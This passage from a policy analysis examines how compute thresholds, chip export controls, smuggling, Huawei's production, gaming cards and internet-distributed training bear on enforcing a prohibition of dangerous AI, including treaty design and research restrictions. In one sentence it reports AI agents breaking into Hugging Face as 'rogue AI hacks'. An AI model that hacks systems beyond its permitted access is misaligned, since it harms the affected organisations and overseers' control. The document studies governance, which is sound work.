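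Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but that the strongest could have used more compute. Nesov thought the likely exceptions were Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold. On this view, the amount of compute that the more dangerous capabilities need is what matters for an agreement. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. These numbers are an outsider's guesses. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, which now looks too high, and an inspector who relied on that estimate would have wrongly placed them above the threshold.

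Nesov's reply is persuasive for agreements with very low limits. Under MIRI's draft treaty, someone with the maximum of 16 unmonitored chips could perform only about a five-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Better training methods would close that gap in about 3.5 years if they cut the compute needed sixfold each year, or 5.7 years if they cut it threefold. The disclosure is a much bigger problem for a prohibition that begins at 10^26 FLOP, because models that advanced the frontier have already been trained with less.

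### Computing that the threshold does not count

Developers can also make a model more capable with computing that doesn't count toward the training total. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues illustrate one way with game-playing programs. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second during play and relied on hand-written rules instead of training. DeepMind's AlphaGo trained neural networks beforehand and examined far fewer positions, even though Go is more complex than chess. Either program could make up for weaker training with more computing during play, or the reverse.

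A language model can do the same by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. Attackers can easily tell whether a program has broken into a computer, but they can't easily tell whether a pathogen design would work.

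Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computing to answer. Ansari gives these figures as an illustration, without supporting measurements. Accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much computing as the last. The extra computing is also needed again for every new problem, whereas a model is trained once. Making up for a hundredfold reduction in training could therefore take a great many chips, which inspectors might notice. But the EU's threshold and the one in Biden's executive order both ignore computing at the time of use. Including it would mean supervising the customers who run models as well as the developers who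 train them.

A developer can instead build on computing that somebody else has already done, for example through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on a trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. That is less than a fifth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, even if the stronger model took a thousand times as much. But until somebody breaks the prohibition, developers have only lawful models to copy. Ansari's earlier review of hardware controls found that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has an independent technical means of checking whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

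California counts the computing used for any later material modification of a model toward its threshold, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total is harder to assign when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another materially modifies it with 3 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But the state defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing on the model to meet the threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. On a literal reading, neither company meets that definition, so California would have no frontier developer to regulate for this model.

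Lawmakers could close that gap by attributing the total to whoever last modified the model, but the law would then cover every start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weights model.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

The case for watching only the largest developers does not depend on small ones staying incapable. Pilz and colleagues describe performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where *i* is the money a developer invests in training, *f_h* converts it into FLOP, and *f_a* converts FLOP into performance. Hardware improves the first conversion and better methods improve the second. An *access effect* follows, because the same performance costs less every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A *performance effect* also follows, since the same money buys a better model.

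Together, the two effects let small developers reach the capabilities that leading developers had earlier, while the current leaders stay ahead. If one laboratory can afford 10^27 FLOP and another 10^25, a tenfold gain in efficiency gives them what 10^28 and 10^26 FLOP would have bought before, so the first keeps its hundredfold advantage.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Those companies can warn others and use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding weaknesses in software before weaker models exploit them. Overseeing the largest developers would then address the most severe risks, at least for a time. This is a good argument for regulating the frontier, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that it covers every danger, since an attacker with a weaker model may still have the advantage in fields such as biotechnology.

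The performance effect helps a prohibition much less when the prohibition is set at a fixed level of danger. Suppose the forbidden capability needs 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the smaller laboratory can build it in about 1.3 years, when efficiency has risen tenfold. The leader's progress doesn't change that date.

If the leader obeys the ban, it also loses most of its advantage. Pilz and colleagues observe that leads shrink where performance has a ceiling. They had technical ceilings in mind, as with programs that read handwritten digits and already score above 99%, but a ban also caps the performance of developers who obey it. The leader stops below the forbidden level while smaller developers keep approaching it. When one of them crosses it, no law-abiding company has a more capable model to defend with or any experience of how such a system behaves.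 The leader could still run many more copies of its permitted models, and governments could use the intervening years to strengthen computer security and public health. These defenses may be enough for some dangers, but they seem unlikely to be enough against a system that could overpower everyone else's.

### Lowering the threshold

To keep forbidding the same capability as training improves, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year. A threshold that was correct on January 1 would be six times too high by the end of December, so they would have to revise it often or build in a generous margin. They could write an annual reduction into the law, but they would have to guess its size. If they assumed a threefold gain and the true figure was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

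Existing procedures weren't designed to lower thresholds as training gets cheaper. The EU's AI Act contains no formula for updating its threshold, as Ansari's hardware review notes, and one group of experts it cites recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Orrick says this review responds to the risk that growing training runs would bring too many developers within the law. Lowering the threshold would bring in even more, and the legislature could ignore a recommendation to do so.

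Officials might also have to watch many more organisations. The roughly 4 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners could support at most about 140 simultaneous hundred-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but about 14,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Most owners of these chips have no interest in training such models, but inspectors would still have to confirm that they weren't doing so, because 290 chips are enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a hundred days.

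Lowering the threshold also forbids more work that is harmless. Many models trained with 10^24 FLOP translate documents or forecast the weather, and their developers would need an exemption or have to give them up. Eventually the threshold would stop being useful. A single H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today fell sixfold each year, one H100 could train a model with that capability in a year's time after five years of such progress, or after about eight years if it fell threefold. Davidson's point about small runs suggests that progress would slow before then, but nobody knows when.

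A government could try to slow the improvement in training methods. If restrictions on research cut the gain to 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than eleven years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty includes such restrictions, while Plan A would speed the spread of new methods by publishing them. But research on training methods needs fewer chips than training a frontier model, and a new method can be shared by email, so inspectors would have to supervise researchers as well as data centres.

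California is considering rules that would depend less on the size of a training run. The state had said that the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. If lawmakers apply the standards as broadly as the announcement suggests, a company that used 10^22 FLOP would need independent testing just as one that used 10^26 would.

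## How hardware spreads beyond the chokepoints

Better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs, and chips are also becoming easier to get. Companies keep buying new ones and can sell their old ones, smugglers carry them past export controls, China is building its own chip industry, and a gaming card can now run models that recently needed a data centre. Chips work as a chokepoint only while their suppliers are few, indispensable, hard to replace and able to recognise a forbidden use, and each of these developments weakens a different one of those conditions.

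### New chips and old ones

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled in a year. Perhaps the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was running, and the rest was waiting to be installed.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even so, it expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chip designers combined had sold by the start of that year.

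Owners outside the largest five held about 5.8 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, nearly as many as the whole world owned a year earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. About two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so most of it should keep working until 2028 or later.

Nvidia doesn't choose who buys its chips second-hand, so a developer refused by Nvidia and the big cloud companies can approach any of the other owners, of whom there are probably thousands. Nobody knows how large the second-hand market is, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not account for the chips that owners retire. As a rough guide, the 6.7 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024 will all be at least three years old by the end of 2027. If their owners sold one in twenty, buyers could get about 330,000, roughly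 ten times the 32,000 needed for a ninety-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Companies can also rent large stocks of chips from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. The owner was xAI, a competing laboratory that had built the site to train its own models, so a regulator's list of cloud companies might well have left it out. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips in Colossus 1 could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

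The growing stock of chips mainly weakens two of the conditions: that suppliers are few, and that a customer refused by one supplier cannot find another. Both weaken as fast as new chips are produced.

### What US export rules allow

The US export controls on China are the largest existing attempt to keep AI chips away from a group of users. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and a year later it tightened the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025 the department began to require a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, but by then the Chinese government had doubts about the chip and restricted imports of it.

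The rules have since loosened. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever let the country buy, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Exporters still need case-by-case approval, and Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, remains off limits.

Congress is close to writing that last restriction into law. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) on 30 April 2026 (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks got it added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the final defence package (Faisal, *US Congress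 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban will probably become law.

A ban on sales does not control chips that have already left the country. Ansari points out that current export controls give officials no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through a third country, or notice when a buyer combines many weaker chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, such as the timed replies described earlier.

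The controls also applied mainly to the movement of hardware and left remote use largely unregulated. In April 2026, a Chinese company could generally still rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre if it was not on a sanctions list and its purpose was lawful. The November 2026 rule on remote computing narrowed that gap.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Even the low end is nine times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in ninety days.

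Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the route, where they leave a lawful supply chain and where they reach buyers in China. For the first estimate, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted that total because some allegations may be false. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion becomes known, and got a median of 530,000.

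The second estimate multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and that most of them sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added about a fifth for chips that bypass dealers. The result was 700,000 chips.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that a quarter of diversion is detected. It is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, a range that alone changes the estimate eightfold. Two earlier estimates are similar but do little to confirm it, because the estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that number to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents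 through 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate from dealers follows the CNAS method.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the $3.2 billion difference may be due to ordinary servers or bookkeeping errors. If all of it was spent on AI servers at the prices in the largest US indictment, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

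The trade inside China is fairly open because selling these chips there is legal. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | US indictment, 2026 |
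| Megaspeed (Singapore) | About 50,000 | About 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | US plea deal, 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | US charges, 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US charges, 2025 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The indictment states that $510 million of it reached China and suggests that at least half did. Megaspeed, a cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 when it catalogued Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the rest went to China.

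Smuggling makes it harder for suppliers to recognise a forbidden use, because the buyer on the invoice looks lawful. The Supermicro case suggests that suppliers could do better. According to prosecutors, the front company had nowhere to store or use most of the servers it ordered, which a visit would have revealed. But the people prosecutors accuse of arranging the sales worked for the supplier. The size of another order, worth $120 million and bound for a Chinese appliance company, prompted Nvidia staff to inspect the equipment to make sure it had been properly installed.

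Smuggled chips sell for roughly one and a half to two times the normal price, so a refused customer can find another source if it has the money. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It may have slowed since, because China can now buy H200s lawfully and prosecutions have disrupted several large operations.

### Huawei as a second supplier

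Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei recently overtook Nvidia, on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China, largely because official Nvidia exports had paused. Huawei remains far behind Nvidia worldwide.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
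| AI chips in 2026 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in 2026, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it passes each wafer through older ones more times and fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC does. These figures come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own version of the ASML machines until after 2030.

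Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and that stockpile should run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory that is better suited to reading prompts than to training models.

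Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output, but even smuggling ten times China's expected domestic supply in 2028 would bring that output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI asked whether Huawei can compete with Nvidia, and the answer seems to be no, at least this decade. But for a prohibition with a fixed threshold, Huawei's total computing power matters much more than how it compares with Nvidia's. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 are 27 times what a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Even the 240,000 Ascend chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory come to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly four such runs at once.

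Real performance would be worse than these figures because Huawei's software is immature. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. But Chinese laboratories have a strong incentive to fix such problems, and a violator can accept a slow and expensive run.

In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about as much AI computing power as the world had running at the end of 2025.

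Huawei therefore weakens the condition that a refused customer has no other supplier, slowly until about 2028 and perhaps quickly after that. How much this matters depends on whether China's government joins the prohibition. If it stays out, Chinese developers have a source of chips that American officials cannot cut off. If it joins, inspectors would have to add Huawei, SMIC, a couple of memory makers and a few smaller chip designers to their list, which would still be short.

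### Gaming cards

Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and the best of these, the RTX 5090, costs under $2,500. Epoch AI finds that one such card can run open-weights models about as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 7 months on two academic tests and a composite index, and 12 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

The comparison ends in August 2025 and probably overstates the small models' abilities, because developers often tune them to do well on particular tests. It covers models with up to about 40 billion parameters, which fit into the card's memory when compressed to roughly four bits per parameter. It also assumes fairly short texts, but reasoning models can write much longer ones, which take up more memory.

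Running a model and training it are very different jobs. Generating one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A card that performs 10^14 useful FLOP per second can do that arithmetic in under a second, though moving data in and out of memory makes it slower in practice. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes

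6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which would keep the card busy for about 600 years.

Nearly all the small models in Epoch AI's comparison came from companies with data centres, such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Some were distilled from stronger models. So the lag is short because large developers keep training these models and giving them away. If they all obeyed a prohibition on training a dangerous model, gamers would have no such model to download.

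Gaming cards almost completely remove the hardware chokepoint for a ban on *possessing* a model that fits on one card. Shops sell the cards to anyone and can't tell which customers want to play games and which want to run a forbidden model. Once someone published the weights of such a model, officials would have to control the file, because they could no longer control the hardware.

### Training over the internet

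Owners of small amounts of hardware can also pool it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. A regulator has one company to deal with in the first case, but in the second there may be hundreds or thousands of people, each contributing a few chips.

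The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of the data and exchange corrections to the model after every step. Over a typical home internet connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) would take eight days. Training it takes about 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

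Researchers have found ways to train a model with far less communication between participants. Participants can train separate copies of the model for up to 500 steps before combining the results. They can also round the corrections so that each takes fewer bits, or send only the largest ones. Other projects divide the model among participants, so that nobody needs enough memory for all of it. Reinforcement learning suits distributed training because most participants only have to generate attempts, which a smaller group can use to update the model.

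Splitting training among participants wastes some of the compute. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued to 10,000 participants, which nobody has tested, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train the same model.

| Training run or network | FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, an early large run over the internet | 6 × 10^22 |
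| Largest internet runs by the end of 2025 | Up to about 6 × 10^23 |
| Folding@home's peak capacity, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, a frontier run in data centres | 5 × 10^26 |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10^27 |

The largest training runs carried out over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the frontier runs of their time. Their compute has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs, and they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen because, although it thinks the technology could support runs that large, it expects the projects to struggle to attract enough hardware.

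Epoch AI expects that training runs over the internet could eventually use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they do now, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. It bases this range on two older networks. One is Folding@home, which simulates proteins and was the largest volunteer computing project. The other is the network of computers that maintain Bitcoin, which consists of about $30 billion of equipment whose owners earn money from running it.

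Like Huawei, these networks may exceed a legal limit even if they fall short of the frontier. A run fifty times the size of their largest so far would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, and one 5,000 times the size would use thirty times California's threshold. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, performs about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. It could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 13 days.

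Internet training makes it harder for suppliers to recognise a forbidden use, since each participant supplies only a small part of the work. It also turns people who would never count as chip suppliers into suppliers. But a network of strangers is hard to keep secret. Suppose every participant had the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year would take about 500 participants if distance caused no loss of efficiency, and roughly 2,000 with the loss described above. Existing projects recruit in public, but an illegal one would have to recruit 2,000 owners of expensive servers without any of them reporting it to the police.

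### Methamphetamine after 1995

Smugglers and Huawei both give customers another source after officials close the first. The time it takes for a new source to appear is easier to measure in an older market. In the 1990s, illegal laboratories in the United States made methamphetamine from ephedrine, an ingredient of cold and cough remedies. In mid-1995 the government shut down major suppliers of the chemical. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used California data to measure the effects.

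| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

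For a while this cut hospital admissions by half, which few measures against drugs have done. Then producers found other distributors and switched to related chemicals, especially pseudoephedrine.

Officials could repeat this success. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), an editorial in the journal *Addiction*, discusses a study of four rules on precursor chemicals. Three of them, from 1989, 1995 and 1997, each led to a sharp fall in hospital admissions in three western states. The fourth failed, which the editorial attributes to poor targeting.

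Only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the chemicals used to make meth, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. The chemicals still leaked, because the factories supplied a large lawful market for medicines and people diverted them further down the supply chain. AI chips leak in much the same way. The smuggler might be someone who buys a server three sales after the chips leave TSMC.

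Later laws targeted the many small buyers instead. States restricted over-the-counter medicines that contained the chemicals, and *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that this cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied laws that made the medicines available only on prescription. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and concluded that use would probably change little, since production could move out of state. So closing a few wholesalers disrupted the market more, at least briefly, than regulating everyone who bought cold medicine. The comparison is rough, because the market had changed by the time the later laws took effect.

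### Why a chip plant is harder to replace

The methamphetamine producers needed a new wholesaler for a chemical that other companies already made, and the price of methamphetamine recovered in four months. A developer cut off from TSMC would need a new leading-edge plant, which takes years and billions of dollars to build and requires machines that only ASML makes. China has a powerful government and an enormous market supporting its attempt to make leading-edge chips. The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment around 2019, and Epoch AI expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still to be a generation or more behind in 2030.

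A chip shortage would also take longer to have an effect, because chips already delivered keep working. Drug users consume what they buy, so the closures of 1995 affected hospitals almost at once.

The analogy to the drug trade fits the trade in finished chips much better. Anyone can register a front company in Malaysia or Singapore, and a smuggler who loses one can probably replace it about as fast as a drug producer replaced a wholesaler. Controls on resellers therefore have to be renewed constantly, while a control on the factories could last a decade or more if the governments that host them kept enforcing it.

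Officials could use that decade to put meters or location checks into new chips, while a handful of companies still make nearly all of them. Ansari warns that this opportunity may last about as long as the work would take. The meters discussed earlier would not be common until 2032 at the earliest, and by then China may be making advanced chips with its own machines.

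## Prohibitions that combine a universal ban with chokepoint controls

Lawmakers can combine chip controls with a capability ban. Chip controls weaken as hardware spreads, and a capability ban gives inspectors little to look at until somebody has built the forbidden system. Several weapons treaties similarly ban an outcome for everyone and supervise the few people who handle the necessary materials.

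The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose. Inspectors can't watch every toxic chemical, so they visit plants that handle the ones on published lists. When attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, they used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The general ban still made the attack illegal, and members added Novichoks to the lists in 2019. Nuclear law has a similar structure. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them, and inspectors concentrate on just over 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

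The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposes a universal ban but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A Russian president admitted the programme only in 1992.

US export controls on AI chips have the opposite gap, since selling a smuggled chip inside China is legal.

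### Who has the duty and who has to prove what

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares a pause on large training runs to a tax system, in which the law defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. People ignore a rule that nobody enforces, and they secretly evade an enforced rule if nobody checks. Auditors need a clear rule to check against.

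The layers of a combined prohibition on AI differ in who has a duty and who loses when the evidence is unclear. The table follows MIRI's draft treaty for chips and training runs, and ordinary criminal law for the universal ban.

| Layer | Who has the duty | Who has to prove what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Everyone | Prosecutors must prove what the system can do | Mostly after someone builds it |
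| Approval of training runs | Developers | Developers must show inspectors their code and data | Before the run |
| Registration of chips | Makers, sellers and owners | Owners must account for their chips and what they do | Continuously |

If inspectors can't determine what a group of registered chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Uncertainty therefore counts against the owner, whereas it would help the defendant in a criminal trial over a model's capabilities.

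The draft also connects the layers with a legal presumption. Its first article forbids superintelligence "by any means", and under its definitions, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Accusers then need to show only that the training exceeded the limits and was unauthorised.

A government might accept that presumption in a dispute with another government, but an American court probably wouldn't apply it to a person. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume criminal intent. Congress could get much the same result by making the unapproved training run a crime in itself, with a lighter sentence than the one for building superintelligence.

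Capability tests can also help with input rules. *Toward a Global Regime* rejects them as the trigger for a pause because they can miss unknown dangers, but would use them to adjust the FLOP threshold. Regulators would lower the limit when a new model matched an older one despite using less training compute. If everyone obeyed a strict limit, the only new models to compare would be small ones. The draft treaty provides for tests of models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, from which officials would learn whether training methods were still improving.

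### From limiting chips to limiting research

Scher and colleagues consider restricting research normally a bad idea but unavoidable here, mainly because better training methods would defeat the chip limit. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, officials would have to cut the unmonitored allowance of 16 H100-equivalents at the same rate. After four years it would be a fifth of one H100, which is less than a top gaming card. Officials would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

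Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Inspectors might get little warning of such a jump. Researchers could also find a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

The draft would restrict research into:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
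- ways to train outside monitored facilities or get around the FLOP limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs, partly because a hidden data centre that used less electricity would be harder to find

An international office would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

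That exemption is hard to apply because a method developed for one purpose often works for others. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. An official reading the paper could reasonably have classified the research as permitted work on an application.

### How many researchers the restrictions could reach

The restrictions would bind everyone in the member countries. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. The number supervised would depend on how cautious officials were.

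The table combines their estimates with a rough cost of interviewing everyone in a group once a year. It assumes that one interviewer can prepare, conduct and write up 100 interviews a year and costs $485,000, the rate in the BIS request for new enforcement staff.

| Group | People | Interviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 | $24 million |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 | $340 million |
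| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 | $4.9 billion |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI, if there are 10 million | 10 million | 100,000 | $49 billion |

The estimate of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 contributors listed for models from six developers. Scher and colleagues roughly doubled that number to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. Many of the 5,000 may not matter much. David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

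Supervising the top companies' staff would take few resources, but the hardest cases are people outside those companies, such as a graduate student with an original idea who has never worked for OpenAI. For chip research, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the manufacturers instead of their million employees, because a small group couldn't build a chip factory.

These estimates also leave out AI models that do research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously seem enough to advance superintelligence much. That judgement is now out of date. In November 2026 METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI used in research. A company could obey every training limit while using its permitted models to develop better training methods. Inspectors would have to check what models were being used for as well as whether anyone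 was training new ones, and those inspections would be much more intrusive.

### Interviews, job checks and whistleblowers

The draft proposes several ways to check compliance with the research restrictions. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related fields, perhaps with the researcher's own government present. They would monitor where these people work and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum.

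Inspectors would also check the code of every training run that needs approval. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Employment records can reveal a secret project if talented people disappear from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A ban on publication would make silence a weaker clue, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too. Officials would have to check what those researchers were working on.

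Whistleblowing works much better against large projects than small ones. If each participant had an independent 2% chance of reporting a project, the probability of at least one report would be 98% for a team of 200 but only 10% for a team of five. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative approach to AI without attracting notice.

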